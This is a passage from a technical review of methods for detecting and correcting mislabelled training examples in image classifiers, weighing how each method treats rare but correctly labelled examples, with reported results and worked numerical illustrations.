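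Few researchers have compared how wrong labels and rare correct ones behave in training. In *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024) reviewed the original tests of 18 methods for finding difficult examples. None of the tests measured how well a method identified long-tail examples, though ten showed some qualitatively. Most tests of wrong labels used uniform random errors, which fall mainly on common kinds of example.

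### Forgetting labels during further training

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, proposed watching how a network loses a label after it has learned it:

1. Divide the training set at random into two halves, A and B.
2. Train a network on A until it fits every label, including the wrong ones.
3. Continue training the same network on B alone.
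4. After each pass through B, check the network's predictions on A. An example's second-split forgetting time is the pass after which the network never again gives its recorded label.

The network forgets wrong labels first because the examples in B conflict with them. If A contains a tabby labelled "dog", B contains thousands of tabbies labelled "cat", and training on those changes the network's prediction for the mislabelled one. B probably contains no camouflaged nightjars, so training on it has little effect on the prediction for the nightjar in A, and the network forgets that label only gradually as its weights drift.

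Maini and colleagues randomly changed 10% of the labels in both halves of several image datasets. The table gives the AUC for finding the wrong labels in A. The methods in the first four rows use only the first stage of training.

| Signal | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning time | 0.834 | 0.740 | 0.700 |
| Number of passes with a correct prediction | 0.912 | 0.900 | 0.899 |
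| Total confidence in the recorded label | 0.786 | 0.947 | 0.860 |
| Number of times the network lost the label | 0.781 | 0.580 | 0.300 |
| Second-split forgetting time | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.865 |
| Learning and forgetting times combined | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.926 |

The paper's introduction reports 0.94 for forgetting time on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.58 to 0.90 for the first-stage signals. That range leaves out total confidence, which did slightly better than forgetting time. On CIFAR-100, counting correct predictions also did better than forgetting time. Forgetting time is therefore not always the best single signal. But combining it with learning time gave the best result on all three datasets, so the two carry partly different information.

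A removal experiment gives better evidence that learning time and forgetting time pick out different examples. On CIFAR-10 with added noise, Maini and colleagues improved test accuracy by removing the examples the network forgot first. Removing those it learned last did little better than removing examples at random. With no added noise, removing the late-learned examples did more harm than random removal, while removing the quickly forgotten ones did less. We would expect this if the late-learned group includes useful rare examples and the quickly forgotten group mostly doesn't.

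The method also worked on text. A language model trained on two halves of the SST-2 film reviews forgot some sentences within three passes, including "The bottom line is the piece works brilliantly", which was labelled negative.

### Why the theory predicts a window

Maini and colleagues also analysed a linear classifier with two classes and many more input dimensions than examples. Half A contains one wrong label on an example from a common group, and one correct label on an example from a group that B lacks. Let $a$ be the classifier's output multiplied by the recorded label, so that a positive value means the classifier still gives that label. Leaving out bounded constants, after some training on B,

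$$a_{\text{wrong}}=\log T-k\mu^2B_1+\xi_1,\qquad a_{\text{rare}}=\log T+\xi_2.$$

The $\log T$ term is the head start from training on A for $T$ passes, and $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are random errors with mean zero. The term $k\mu^2B_1$ is the pull from examples in B in the same group as the mislabelled one, where $k$ is the number of input dimensions that identify the group, $\mu$ is the strength of the signal in each, and $B_1$ is the total weight that training has given to that group's examples in B.

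As $B_1$ grows, $a_{\text{wrong}}$ turns negative. The growth does not affect the rare example this way, so with high probability there is a period when the classifier no longer fits the wrong label but still fits the rare one. This probability rises with the number of dimensions if a fixed share of them carries the signal.

With unlimited training on B, the influence of A fades and the classifier eventually forgets the rare label too. But its prediction on the mislabelled example approaches the true label, while its prediction on the rare one becomes random. Recording which label replaces the old one, as well as when the change happens, could therefore help distinguish the two cases.

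The formula also implies that the method should fail when the wrong label is on an example from a rare group. In that case, B contains no other members of the group and $B_1$ is zero. The two expressions then have the same form, and forgetting time can't distinguish a wrong label from a right one.

### What the forgetting experiments leave out

In the main synthetic-data experiment of *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, all the wrong labels were on examples from common groups. In the supplement, they were on examples from rare groups instead. The network then forgot them about as slowly as rare correct labels, and on the whole its predictions did not switch to the true class during the experiment. This is the closest available test of a mislabelled singleton, and the signal that had distinguished wrong labels from rare correct ones disappeared, as the formula predicts.

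The test of rare examples on real images was easier. Maini and colleagues grouped CIFAR-100's 100 classes into 20 larger ones, such as "trees", and kept about 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images of the five subgroups in each. The network learned the smaller subgroups later, but how quickly it forgot an image had little to do with subgroup size. This is good evidence that forgetting time doesn't simply measure rarity. But even the smallest subgroup had about 16 images in each half after the split, so B still contained images that supported the labels in A, which would not be true for a singleton in A.

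They had first tried the patterns of visible body parts and bus views that Feldman used to illustrate long tails. A pattern's frequency did not correlate strongly with how soon the network learned it. They suggest that other kinds of difficulty interfered, since a network can learn a rare pattern quickly if it is simple.

A network can also forget correct labels quickly if it learns a misleading rule from B. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from aeroplanes, the first examples it forgot included horses against blue backgrounds and planes against green ones. Most planes appear against the sky, so further training on B made the network more likely to classify horses against blue backgrounds as planes. These photographs are correctly labelled exceptions, like the cow on sand, but a filter based on forgetting time would treat them as likely errors.

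The second-stage learning rate matters too. At a very low rate, the network can fit B without forgetting much of A, and at a very high rate, training can erase almost everything. At reasonable settings the signal was fairly stable, with a correlation of about 0.8 between runs with different random seeds and about 0.6 between architectures. The set of examples forgotten first was more consistent across architectures. Forgetting time still separated wrong labels when Maini and colleagues used the Adam optimizer, which made learning time almost useless.

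*Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) studied a related measure, how often pretrained networks lose and relearn each label within a single training run. Rankings of examples by this measure had correlations of only 0.37 to 0.59 between runs. On a set of retinal scans, the correlation was 0.30 between two architectures, compared with 0.45 and 0.59 between runs of the same architecture. Second-split forgetting is a different measure, but these results are a reason to average several runs before judging an individual label.

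### Does added variation help?

A second approach uses the fact that extra information helps a network learn a rare correct label but not a wrong one. In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) tried to create some of this information with data augmentation, using random horizontal flips and crops to make altered copies of training images.

They built versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which 20% of examples were atypical, 20% had shuffled labels and 60% were typical. During training, they ranked all the examples by the probability that the network gave the recorded label, under three policies:

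- With no augmentation, the rankings of atypical and mislabelled examples overlapped heavily, and the overlap grew during training.
- With augmentation of every image, the atypical examples rose in the ranking while the mislabelled ones mostly stayed at the bottom. Some overlap returned late in training, as the network began to memorize the wrong labels.
- With targeted augmentation, the network saw altered versions of every image for three passes and then only of the 20% with the lowest probabilities. The two groups stayed apart throughout training.

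Targeted augmentation also gave the highest test accuracy on CIFAR-10. In one version of the dataset, it reached 83.1%, compared with 67.7% for augmenting everything and 60.7% for no augmentation. On CIFAR-100, augmenting everything gave better accuracy than the targeted policy (54.3% against 48.8% in the same version), even though the targeted policy separated the two groups best.

How far this applies to Feldman's tail depends on how the atypical images were chosen. In the version with those accuracies, they were chosen at random and appeared once in the training set, while typical images appeared twice as exact copies, so a photograph of an ordinary dog could count as atypical. The other version is more relevant because its atypical images were the 20% with the lowest consistency scores, a published measure of how well an image fits the rest of the dataset. It produced a similar separation.

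In both versions, D'souza and colleagues again shuffled labels only for examples outside the atypical group. Augmentation would probably not help much with a mislabelled atypical example. Flipping and cropping the mislabelled colugo produces more colugos labelled "bird", and there are no correctly labelled colugos to contradict them. It also adds no new information about the species, whereas a second photograph with an independent label would.

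### Entropy and agreement over time

Entropy measures a network's uncertainty without using the recorded label. Its value, $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes and zero when it is certain. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, found that entropy fell steadily during training for correctly labelled medical images but tended to stay high for mislabelled ones. However, difficult images with correct labels could have almost the same entropy curves as mislabelled images. For example, the curves for a mole correctly labelled "nevus" and another wrongly labelled "melanoma" were nearly indistinguishable.

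They therefore gave entropy a sign. It counts as positive on each pass where the network's top prediction matches the recorded label and as negative where it doesn't. The signed entropy integral adds these values over all of training:

$$\mathrm{SEI}(x,y)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t\,H_t,\qquad s_t=\begin{cases}+1&\text{if the top prediction at pass }t\text{ is }y\\-1&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy at pass $t$. A difficult correct image typically starts with negative values, then turns positive once the network learns it. A mislabelled image tends to stay negative. To choose a cut-off, Li, Zheng and colleagues gave some images a label from an invented extra class and used the average score of those images.

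They tested the method on skin lesions, retinal photographs and prostate tissue, and directed the label errors towards classes that a reference network tended to confuse. The table shows F1 scores at 10% noise. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged labels that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong labels that the method flags).

| Method | Skin lesions | Retinas | Prostate tissue |
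|---|---|---|---|
| Signed entropy over all of training | 47.8% | 46.6% | 73.2% |
| Unsigned entropy over all of training | 35.3% | 42.9% | 51.8% |
| Signed entropy on the last pass only | 35.7% | 39.2% | 41.7% |
| Best competing method | 43.0% | 42.6% | 61.3% |

Both the sign and the sum over time improved detection. The method also did best on real annotation errors, with an F1 of 83.6% on chest X-rays, against 80.3% for the nearest competitor, and 81.4% on CIFAR-100N (CIFAR-100 relabelled by human annotators), against 79.2%. But at 10% noise its F1 on skin and retinal images was below 50%, which means that precision, recall or both were also below 50%, so it was a weak basis for deleting those images automatically.

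On a single pass, the formula gives more weight to a hesitant disagreement with the recorded label than to a confident one. With two classes, the signed entropy is −0.06 if the network is 99% sure the label is wrong, but −0.67, about 12 times as large, if it leans against the label by only 60% to 40%. This needn't cause trouble if the network remains uncertain about mislabelled images, as it did in these experiments. But a correctly labelled rare image that the network narrowly gets wrong for many passes could accumulate more negative evidence than an obvious error.

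We can't tell from the experiments how often that happens. The artificial errors depended on an image's class but were equally likely to fall on any image within it, so they were not concentrated on unusual images. Li, Zheng and colleagues also limit the method to images with one definite label, leaving out cases where experts legitimately disagree.

### Curvature finds fragile labels, whether right or wrong

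Merullo and colleagues used curvature to edit memorized material out of a trained network. Other researchers have used related measures to score individual examples. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measured how quickly the gradient of the loss changes as an image's pixels change. They added small random perturbations $hv$ to each image $x$ and averaged

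$$\big\|\nabla_x L(x+hv)-\nabla_x L(x)\big\|^2$$

over several perturbations and all passes of training. The value is high when the network's fit to a label depends on precise details of the image.

With 1% of labels randomly changed, this score identified the errors with an AUC of 0.974 on CIFAR-10 and 0.909 on CIFAR-100. At 10% noise, the figures were 0.929 and 0.843. But Garg and colleagues proposed the score as a measure of memorization, and the images with the highest values included rare and ambiguous ones as well as mislabelled ones. Its cosine similarity with Feldman and Zhang's memorization scores was 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. (Cosine similarity can overstate the match between positive scores. Two unrelated sets of scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 would reach 0.75.)

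High curvature can reveal duplicate images with different labels. When Garg and colleagues trained on ImageNet without weight decay, 45 of the 100 images with the highest curvature belonged to such pairs. A classifier can't fit both labels for the same image, but both may be correct. For example, a photograph of wine and a corkscrew could reasonably be labelled as either.

Another approach is to perturb the network's weights instead of the image. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) measures how much each example's loss varies across nearby weight settings. In an ImageNet network trained with 1,000 wrong labels, this variance identified them with an AUC of 0.958. The proposed explanation is that memorizing a label requires precise weights, while a label supported by shared features tolerates small changes. But a correctly labelled nightjar that the network had memorized would also require precise weights.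 Adding noise to a network's internal activations has the same problem. *APEX* measures how much noise it takes to change a network's prediction, and finds that images with high memorization scores need less.

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) looks for training examples worth keeping by flagging those on which a fully trained network's predictions are easily disturbed. On Waterbirds, this flagged 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but only 7.3% and 3.5% of birds on their usual backgrounds. A data cleaner who assumed the flagged examples were mislabelled would have removed most of the photographs that show the background is misleading.

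### Checking whether another label fits better

A more specific test checks whether another label would suit the example better. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) develops one that works even after a network has fitted its wrong labels. By then the loss on those labels is tiny, but the direction of the gradient still contains information.

If a network gives label $y$ probability $p_y$, the gradient of the loss is the factor $1-p_y$ multiplied by a pattern that depends on the image and the label. Fitting the label drives $1-p_y$ towards zero and shrinks the gradient. Dividing the gradient by its total size cancels the factor and leaves the pattern. The test then works as follows:

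1. Calculate each example's pattern under its recorded label, using the absolute values of the gradient in part of the network.
2. Average the patterns within each recorded class.
3. Find the other class whose average is most similar to the example's pattern.
4. Recalculate the pattern with that class as the label. Flag the example if the new pattern fits the new class better than the old pattern fitted the old one.

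A tabby labelled "dog" has a pattern that matches neither the dogs nor the cats. Changing the label to "cat" makes its pattern resemble those of the other cats. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators had mislabelled about 40% of images, the method had an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96 after the network had fitted nearly all the errors. By then, the AUCs for loss, gradient size and a measure of self-influence had fallen to between 0.73 and 0.76.

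The method also flagged few correct labels. On clean CIFAR-100, it flagged 9.0% of examples after two passes of training but only 1.0% after 40. Feldman and Zhang found that about 36% of CIFAR-100 images had memorization scores above 0.25. If those images were also the difficult ones here, the method flagged almost none of them after 40 passes. The comparison is loose because Li, Fan and colleagues started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, which could already recognise many images that a new network would have to memorize.

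The method is much weaker on plausible mistakes. With 1,000 classes, it found 97% of labels that the researchers had changed to a random species but only 49% of those changed to a related one. On human-labelled CIFAR-100, it found 54% of errors between broad categories and 28% of errors within them. It also found fewer errors on images that the annotators had disagreed about. People often confuse rare animals with a close relative, so an average over all errors probably overstates how well the method would work on the tail.

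### When the errors are in the tail

Small classes can have very high error rates even when annotators seldom make mistakes. Suppose a dataset contains 5,000 cats and ten colugos, and annotators mislabel 1% of the cats as colugos. The "colugo" class then has 50 cats and at most ten colugos, so at least 83% of its labels are wrong. *Label-Noise Learning with Intrinsically Long-Tailed Data* identifies high noise rates in small classes as one reason selection methods fail there. A test that compares each image with the rest of its labelled class could even flag the colugos as errors and keep the cats.

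*Robust Long-Tailed Learning under Label Noise* proposes a partial remedy. It compares examples within each class by their distance from a typical representation of that class instead of by their loss, so members of small classes aren't compared with members of large ones. This could help with a small class that has a recognisable centre. It helps less with an unusual member of a large class, such as a nightjar among birds, because that example is also far from the typical representation.

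These studies place noise in rare classes, whereas Feldman's theorem is mostly about rare subpopulations within classes. A test closer to the theorem would take training images that are each known to be the only useful example for some test image, change the labels of a random subset, and measure how well a detector separates the changed labels from the unchanged ones. Apart from the synthetic experiment on second-split forgetting, none of the studies described here did this.

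### How can detectors work if the theorem is right?

Feldman's theorem applies to every algorithm, including one that runs a detector before deciding which labels to fit. If the labels of different points are independent, as in the simplest version of the theorem's model, the other labels provide no evidence about whether a singleton's label is wrong. The network's behaviour during training provides no evidence either, because it is calculated from the same labels.

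The detectors depend on real photographs resembling one another. Second-split forgetting needs similar examples in the other half, and the gradient test needs another class that fits better. The confidence margin already accounts for such evidence and is zero for the mislabelled tabby, so detecting that error doesn't contradict the theorem. A pretrained network can also use knowledge from outside the training set, which in Feldman's model would be part of the prior over labels.

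However, resemblance to another class is not enough to reject a label. In the earlier calculation, the collection's only colugo looked most like an "other mammal", but its recorded label "bird" was still more likely to be right. A detector that uses only resemblance would flag the colugo. We also need to know how common errors are to decide whether the flag is probably right.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

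Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of 1,000 singletons have wrong labels, and that a detector flags 90% of the wrong labels and 10% of the correct ones. It flags 45 wrong labels and 95 correct ones, so only 32% of the labels it flags are wrong. If the scores for wrong and correct labels followed two bell curves of equal width, this detector would have an AUC of about 0.965, higher than any CIFAR-10 result in the forgetting experiments.

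The flagged labels are correct for 68% of those singletons. By the break-even rule, discarding them helps only if the rest of the data can predict their true labels more than 68% of the time. That is hard for singletons that look unlike everything else. For 90% of its flags to be real errors while it still catches 45 of them, the detector could flag only five of the 950 correct labels, a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%.

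In *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images*, Zhang, Shou and colleagues obtained similar figures on real images with artificial errors. They reversed 6% of the labels on 10,788 retinal photographs and grouped the photographs by how their losses changed over eight passes of training. The method caught 75% of the wrong labels and flagged 4.85% of the correct ones. Even so, about half of the flagged photographs (492 of 980) had correct labels. The mislabelled photographs it missed included diseased eyes with small lesions and healthy eyes with reflections or stains on the image, which resembled the class they had wrongly been given.

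False alarms are also unlikely to be spread evenly across examples. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) acknowledges that its method may remove ambiguous but correctly labelled examples when it cannot clearly separate them from errors. If the false-alarm rate in the illustration were 30% for singletons instead of 10%, only 14% of the flags would be right. The error rate matters just as much. If 29% of singletons had wrong labels, as in the earlier case where all the errors fell on them, the original detector would be right about 79% of its flags. Discarding the flagged labels would then help if the rest of the data could predict the correct label for more than 21% of the flagged examples. Choosing between these policies therefore requires the error rate and the false-alarm rate among singletons, which an AUC for the whole dataset does not provide.

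## What can remove wrong labels while keeping rare knowledge?

In the last example, the detector flagged 140 of 1,000 singletons, and 95 of those 140 had correct labels. Whether the correct labels are kept depends on what the person cleaning the data does next. The table shows how five actions would affect two flagged photographs, the clear tabby labelled "dog" and the camouflaged nightjar correctly labelled "bird", using the same invented percentages as before.

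| Action | Tabby wrongly labelled "dog" | Nightjar correctly labelled "bird" |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the label | Other tabbies supply "cat" | The network says "bird" in 6% of runs instead of 97% |
| Give it less weight | The network fits "dog" later or not at all | The same happens to "bird" |
| Replace it with the network's guess | "Dog" becomes "cat" | "Bird" usually becomes a wrong label |
| Ask a second annotator | Disagreement exposes the error | Agreement confirms the label |
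| Remove its effect after training | The network returns to "cat" | The network may lose "bird" |

### Dropping, down-weighting and relabelling

Dropping a label does little harm when similar examples remain. *Few-Shot Unlearning by Model Inversion* (2022) tested a case where none did, using a version of MNIST in which a subgroup of 7s had wrong labels. Even with every wrong label identified, erasing those images gave substantially worse results than correcting their labels, because the network's answers on that subgroup became unpredictable. Dropping a singleton has the same effect, because a singleton is a subgroup of one.

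Down-weighting keeps every example but changes how strongly each one pulls on the network. Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *LiLAW*, multiply each example's loss by

$$W=\sigma(\alpha s-m)+\sigma(m-\beta s)+e^{-(\delta s-m)^2/2},$$

where $s$ is the probability the network gives the recorded label, $m$ is the highest probability it gives any label, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. After each training batch, the method adjusts $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\delta$ (with $\alpha\ge\delta\ge\beta\ge1$) to reduce the weighted loss on a separate validation batch, whose labels may also contain errors.

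For a strongly contradicted label, where $s$ approaches 0 and $m$ approaches 1, the weight approaches 1.61 whatever the values of the three parameters. A label that the network predicts with full confidence has a weight between 1 and 2.5, so the contradicted label has at least 64% of the confident label's weight and can even exceed it. This protects the nightjar but also the tabby's false label, because any two examples with the same $s$ and $m$ get the same weight.

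Other weighting schemes disadvantage rare examples more. *Classifying Long-tailed and Label-noise Data via Disentangling and Unlearning* (2025) describes HAR, a method that regularizes most strongly where uncertainty is high and examples are sparse, and a correctly labelled singleton usually meets both conditions.

Relabelling is the riskiest of the three for a singleton. The new label is right with probability $g$, the chance that the rest of the data predicts the true label, so the break-even rule is the same as for dropping. But relabelling trains the network on a guess as if an annotator had supplied it, whereas dropping leaves the network with no label to fit for that example.

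### Why one loss threshold discards rare classes

Suppose a dataset has 5,000 cats and 20 pangolins, and some images in both classes have wrong labels. Partway through training, the network gives these probabilities to the recorded labels:

| Images | Probability of recorded label | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cats labelled "cat" | 95% | 0.05 |
| Other animals labelled "cat" | 5% | 3.0 |
| Pangolins labelled "pangolin" | 2% | 3.9 |
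| Other animals labelled "pangolin" | 0.1% | 6.9 |

A cut-off of 1 removes every error, but also every pangolin. To keep the pangolins, we have to raise the cut-off above 3.9, which also keeps all the images wrongly labelled "cat". Using a separate cut-off for each label, such as 1 for "cat" and 5 for "pangolin", removes the errors and keeps the pangolins.

In *Identifying Hard Noise in Long-Tailed Sample Distribution*, Yi, Tang and colleagues (2022) measured how much noise-removal methods can reduce accuracy when classes differ in size. On a balanced set of animal photographs with real annotation errors, Nested Co-teaching, which selects low-loss examples, reached 84.9% accuracy, compared with 81.3% for ordinary training. They then cut the training set so that its largest class was 100 times the size of its smallest. On a balanced test set, ordinary training reached 53.0% and Nested Co-teaching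 only 39.0%.

### Comparing examples within a class

RoLT, the within-class distance method from *Robust Long-Tailed Learning under Label Noise*, has four steps:

1. Average the network's features over all images with the same recorded label to get the class's prototype.
2. Measure each image's distance from its prototype.
3. Fit two bell curves to the distances within each class, and flag the images that more probably belong to the farther curve.
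4. Recalculate the prototype without the flagged images and repeat the split.

The table gives AUCs for using distance to separate wrong from correct labels on a version of CIFAR-100 whose largest class was 100 times the size of its smallest.

| Images in class | 20% noise | 50% noise |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 0.952 | 0.920 |
| 20 to 100 | 0.934 | 0.874 |
| Fewer than 20 | 0.828 | 0.736 |
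| Average over all classes | 0.906 | 0.852 |

Distance still carries information in small classes, but much less than the average suggests.

RoLT keeps the flagged images but gives each one a soft label. A quarter of the label's weight goes to the network's prediction, a quarter to the class with the nearest prototype, a quarter to the recorded label, and a quarter is spread evenly over all classes. If there are ten classes and a nightjar correctly labelled "bird" is flagged, the network's prediction and the nearest prototype may both be "reptile". In that case "reptile" gets 52.5% of the weight and "bird" gets 27.5%, so the network trains mostly towards the wrong label.

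At 50% noise, soft labels raised average accuracy from 14.8% to 20.6%, in runs that also gave small classes more weight late in training. In the smallest classes, accuracy rose only from 3.4% to 6.2%. RoLT always fits two curves, so it can flag correct labels even in a dataset without errors. In tests on clean data, its average accuracy was still slightly to clearly higher than that of ordinary training.

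Class-specific distances don't solve the same problem within a class. *Long-Tailed Classification Based on Coarse-Grained Leading Forest and Multi-Center Loss* (2023) gives the example of a black swan and a white rooster. A filter that removes the images least like the rest of the "swan" class may remove the black swan and keep a white rooster labelled "swan". The paper instead groups similar images within each class and looks for possible wrong labels among images in sparse regions that are also in small groups or at the edges of groups. This could protect black swans if there are several of them, but a lone black swan could still be flagged because it would be a very small group in a sparse region.

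### When most labels in a rare class are wrong

In the earlier "colugo" class, cats outnumber colugos, so using distance from the class average to find wrong labels would flag the real colugos. TABASCO, the method in *Label-Noise Learning with Intrinsically Long-Tailed Data*, checks for this problem. If two classes have nearly identical centres, it assumes that the class with fewer confidently recognised examples consists mostly of images from the other. In that class, it keeps the images far from the centre instead of those close to it.

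TABASCO has a second signal for classes whose errors come from many sources. It multiplies a standard measure of disagreement between prediction and label by the ratio of the highest predicted probability to the recorded label's probability, up to a cap. If the network gives the recorded label 5% for two images, the unweighted measure is the same for both. But for the mislabelled tabby it gives "cat" 90%, a ratio of 18, while for the nightjar it spreads its probability across labels and gives none more than 20%, a ratio of 4. The ratio is higher when the network strongly favours another label than when it is unsure, which is close to what the confidence margin requires.

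The ratio alone raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 only from 55.8% to 56.7%. The full method did better when errors followed a fixed pattern between classes. With 40% of labels wrong and the largest class ten times the size of the smallest, it reached 50.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 44.7% for the best competitor. The paper plots results by class and reports that small classes improved without a loss in large ones.

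Yi and colleagues address mislabelled images that resemble the rare class, such as a porcupine labelled "hedgehog". With few hedgehogs to learn from, a network may treat spines as the defining feature, in which case the porcupine fits its wrong label well. Their method, H2E, trains a noise detector on three versions of the data: one with the original class sizes, one with equal class sizes and one in which rare classes dominate. Each version also alters the images differently. The detector has to work well on all three, which discourages it from relying on features that go with a class in only one version. H2E then blends pairs of images, giving less weight to the one with the more doubtful label. This reduces the influence of suspected errors without deleting them.

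On a 100-class dataset with wrong labels collected from the web, H2E beat MentorMix, a noise-removal method, by about 20% on average in the rarest quarter of classes. Its overall advantage was about 6 points at 30% noise, which understates the benefit to rare classes. But those rare classes had several images each, so we can't infer from this result what happened to one-off images in large classes.

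### Evidence from outside the dataset

A pretrained model can judge a label using knowledge that the dataset's errors have not affected. *CARE* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. For each image, it combines the recorded label, the classes whose names CLIP matches most closely to the image, and the top predictions of a version of CLIP fine-tuned on the dataset. It considers more candidate classes when a class is common and fewer when it is rare, so that common classes don't easily displace rare ones.

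On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100 with half of its labels wrong, the method had these effects:

| | Common classes | Middle | Rare classes | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels before correction | 36.0% | 56.9% | 72.8% | 50.0% |
| Wrong labels after correction | 18.1% | 33.3% | 53.3% | 27.8% |
| Accuracy without correction | 83.4% | 79.1% | 72.3% | 78.7% |
| Accuracy with correction | 81.8% | 81.1% | 77.3% | 80.3% |

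Accuracy rose by 5 points on rare classes, although more than half of their labels were still wrong, and fell by 1.6 points on common classes. In a separate comparison, a method that treated all classes alike reduced the share of wrong labels from 50% to 25%, but accuracy fell from 79.5% to 76.8%. CARE left slightly more wrong labels (28%) but raised accuracy to 80.9%. The number of errors removed is a poor measure of success because it doesn't show which classes the errors came from or what damage the corrections did.

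Most of CARE's accuracy comes from CLIP itself. When the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest and half of the labels were wrong, the best of the compared methods that did not use CLIP reached 39.1% accuracy. CLIP reached 64.4% without training on the dataset, and 75.3% after fine-tuning with a standard adjustment for class size. CARE's label correction added 1.4 points. Pretraining raises $g$ in the break-even rule, so replacing a doubtful label becomes less risky. But a class that is rare in this dataset may have been common in CLIP's training data, so we should expect less help with classes that are rare everywhere.

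*Learning from Imperfect Text Guidance* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, uses CLIP's predictions only when their agreement with the recorded labels across a batch is too low. It then trains the network partly towards CLIP's probabilities for every image in that batch. The network's prediction for a correctly labelled singleton in such a batch would therefore be pulled towards CLIP's guess, whether or not the singleton's own label was doubtful.

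### What a second label buys

A second annotator provides new evidence about a particular image. Suppose annotators err on 10% of images, independently of one another, and their errors fall evenly on nine wrong classes. Two annotators are both right 81% of the time and choose the same wrong class 0.1 × 0.1/9, or about 0.11%, of the time. If they agree, the chance that they are wrong is

$$\frac{0.0011}{0.81+0.0011}\approx 0.14\%.$$

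Agreement between annotators is much less reliable when they share misunderstandings. Suppose each annotator still errs on 10% of images, but when the first errs, the second repeats the error half the time and otherwise gives the right answer. Both are then right on 85% of images and make the same error on 5%. When they agree, they are wrong 5/90, or about 5.6%, of the time, 40 times as often as when their errors are independent.

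In the Zipf example, about 8,500 of the 50,000 training photographs are singletons, and at this error rate 850 of them have wrong labels. If errors are independent, labeling every singleton a second time would confirm about nine wrong labels and produce about 1,600 disagreements to resolve. If half of the errors repeat, it would confirm 425 wrong labels. Choosing annotators with different training, or showing them a field guide, could therefore help more than adding annotators.

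A detector can reduce the amount of relabeling by flagging which labels to check. Suppose a second annotator labels the 140 flagged singletons, again with independent errors on 10% of them, and we use the new label each time. About 126 of these labels will then be right, compared with 95 before, which raises the number of correct labels in the full set of 1,000 singletons from 950 to about 981. When a flagged label was already correct, deletion would lose it, but relabeling usually just adds an unnecessary check.

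If a second nightjar photograph is labelled independently, and all nightjars share a true label, agreement between the two labels is as reassuring as agreement between two annotators. Unlike a second annotation, the new photograph also shows the bird from another angle, which can help the network recognise the next one. More importantly, it shows that the kind recurs. In the two-frequency example, 27% of singletons belong to atypical kinds and the rest are outliers. But about 4,600 atypical kinds appear exactly twice, while the expected number of outlier kinds that do so is about 0.25, so a kind seen twice is almost certainly worth learning.

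A second example can be hard to find. If one in 50,000 photographs shows a nightjar, collecting another 50,000 gives only a 63% chance of including one, and someone must recognise it as the same kind. Getting a second label for the first photograph takes one more judgment, but it can't show whether the photograph is atypical or an outlier. A targeted search for nightjars would take less work than random collection if the person searching already suspects that the image shows a nightjar.

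### Removing the effect after training

People sometimes discover wrong labels only after they have trained a model. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of flagged examples without retraining from scratch. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (de Santana and Cordeiro, 2026) compares methods including fine-tuning, which continues training on the unflagged examples alone; random labelling, which gives each flagged example a random label and briefly trains on the whole set; and gradient ascent, which pushes the network away from the flagged labels.

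On CIFAR-10 with label errors between similar classes at a 40% rate, retraining without the errors raised accuracy from 89.4% to 93.3%. Fine-tuning reached 92.8%, random labelling 92.4% and gradient ascent 89.5%. On Food-101N, a collection of food photographs with real label errors, retraining raised accuracy from 71.3% to 74.2% in 422 minutes, and random labelling raised it to 73.1% in 41 minutes. The Food-101N figures come from single runs.

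These methods could treat a wrongly flagged nightjar very differently. Random labelling trains the network to give it a label that is probably wrong. Fine-tuning relies on forgetting, and in the second-split experiments, networks forgot labels contradicted by other examples sooner than labels on rare kinds. Brief fine-tuning might therefore remove the tabby's "dog" and leave the nightjar's "bird" mostly intact. This comparison did not test that. De Santana and Cordeiro studied errors that the detector missed, but they list as untested what happens when correct examples are wrongly flagged and unlearned.

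They also report that removing wrongly labelled images can reduce accuracy when the images belong to none of the dataset's classes. When such images made up 30% of the data, removing them and retraining lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 93.8%. They suggest that the images still helped the network learn useful features. The size of the effect is doubtful, though, because two of their settings leave the same share of correctly labelled images after removal (40%), yet retraining reached 91.0% accuracy in one and 75.6% in the other.

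### When only some errors are known

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, studied the more realistic case in which a developer has found only some of the errors. Retraining without the known errors is no longer an ideal standard in this case, because the unknown errors stay in the data. A corrective method has to use the known errors to undo the effect of all of them, without lowering accuracy elsewhere.

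They tested two kinds of corruption. In the first, they added a small white pattern to some images and changed the labels to a single class, so the network learned to give that label whenever the pattern appeared. In the second, they swapped the labels of half the images in two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. With the pattern, retraining didn't help until the developer had found at least 80% of the corrupted images, even though the corrupted images made up only 1% of the training set. With the swapped labels, retraining helped steadily more as the developer found more of the errors.

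Selective Synaptic Dampening shrinks the weights that matter far more to the known errors than to the rest of the data. It removed the pattern's effect when only 10% of the corrupted images were known. It failed completely on the swapped labels, apparently because no small set of weights caused the confusion. Even where it worked, it lowered accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images by about 9 points.

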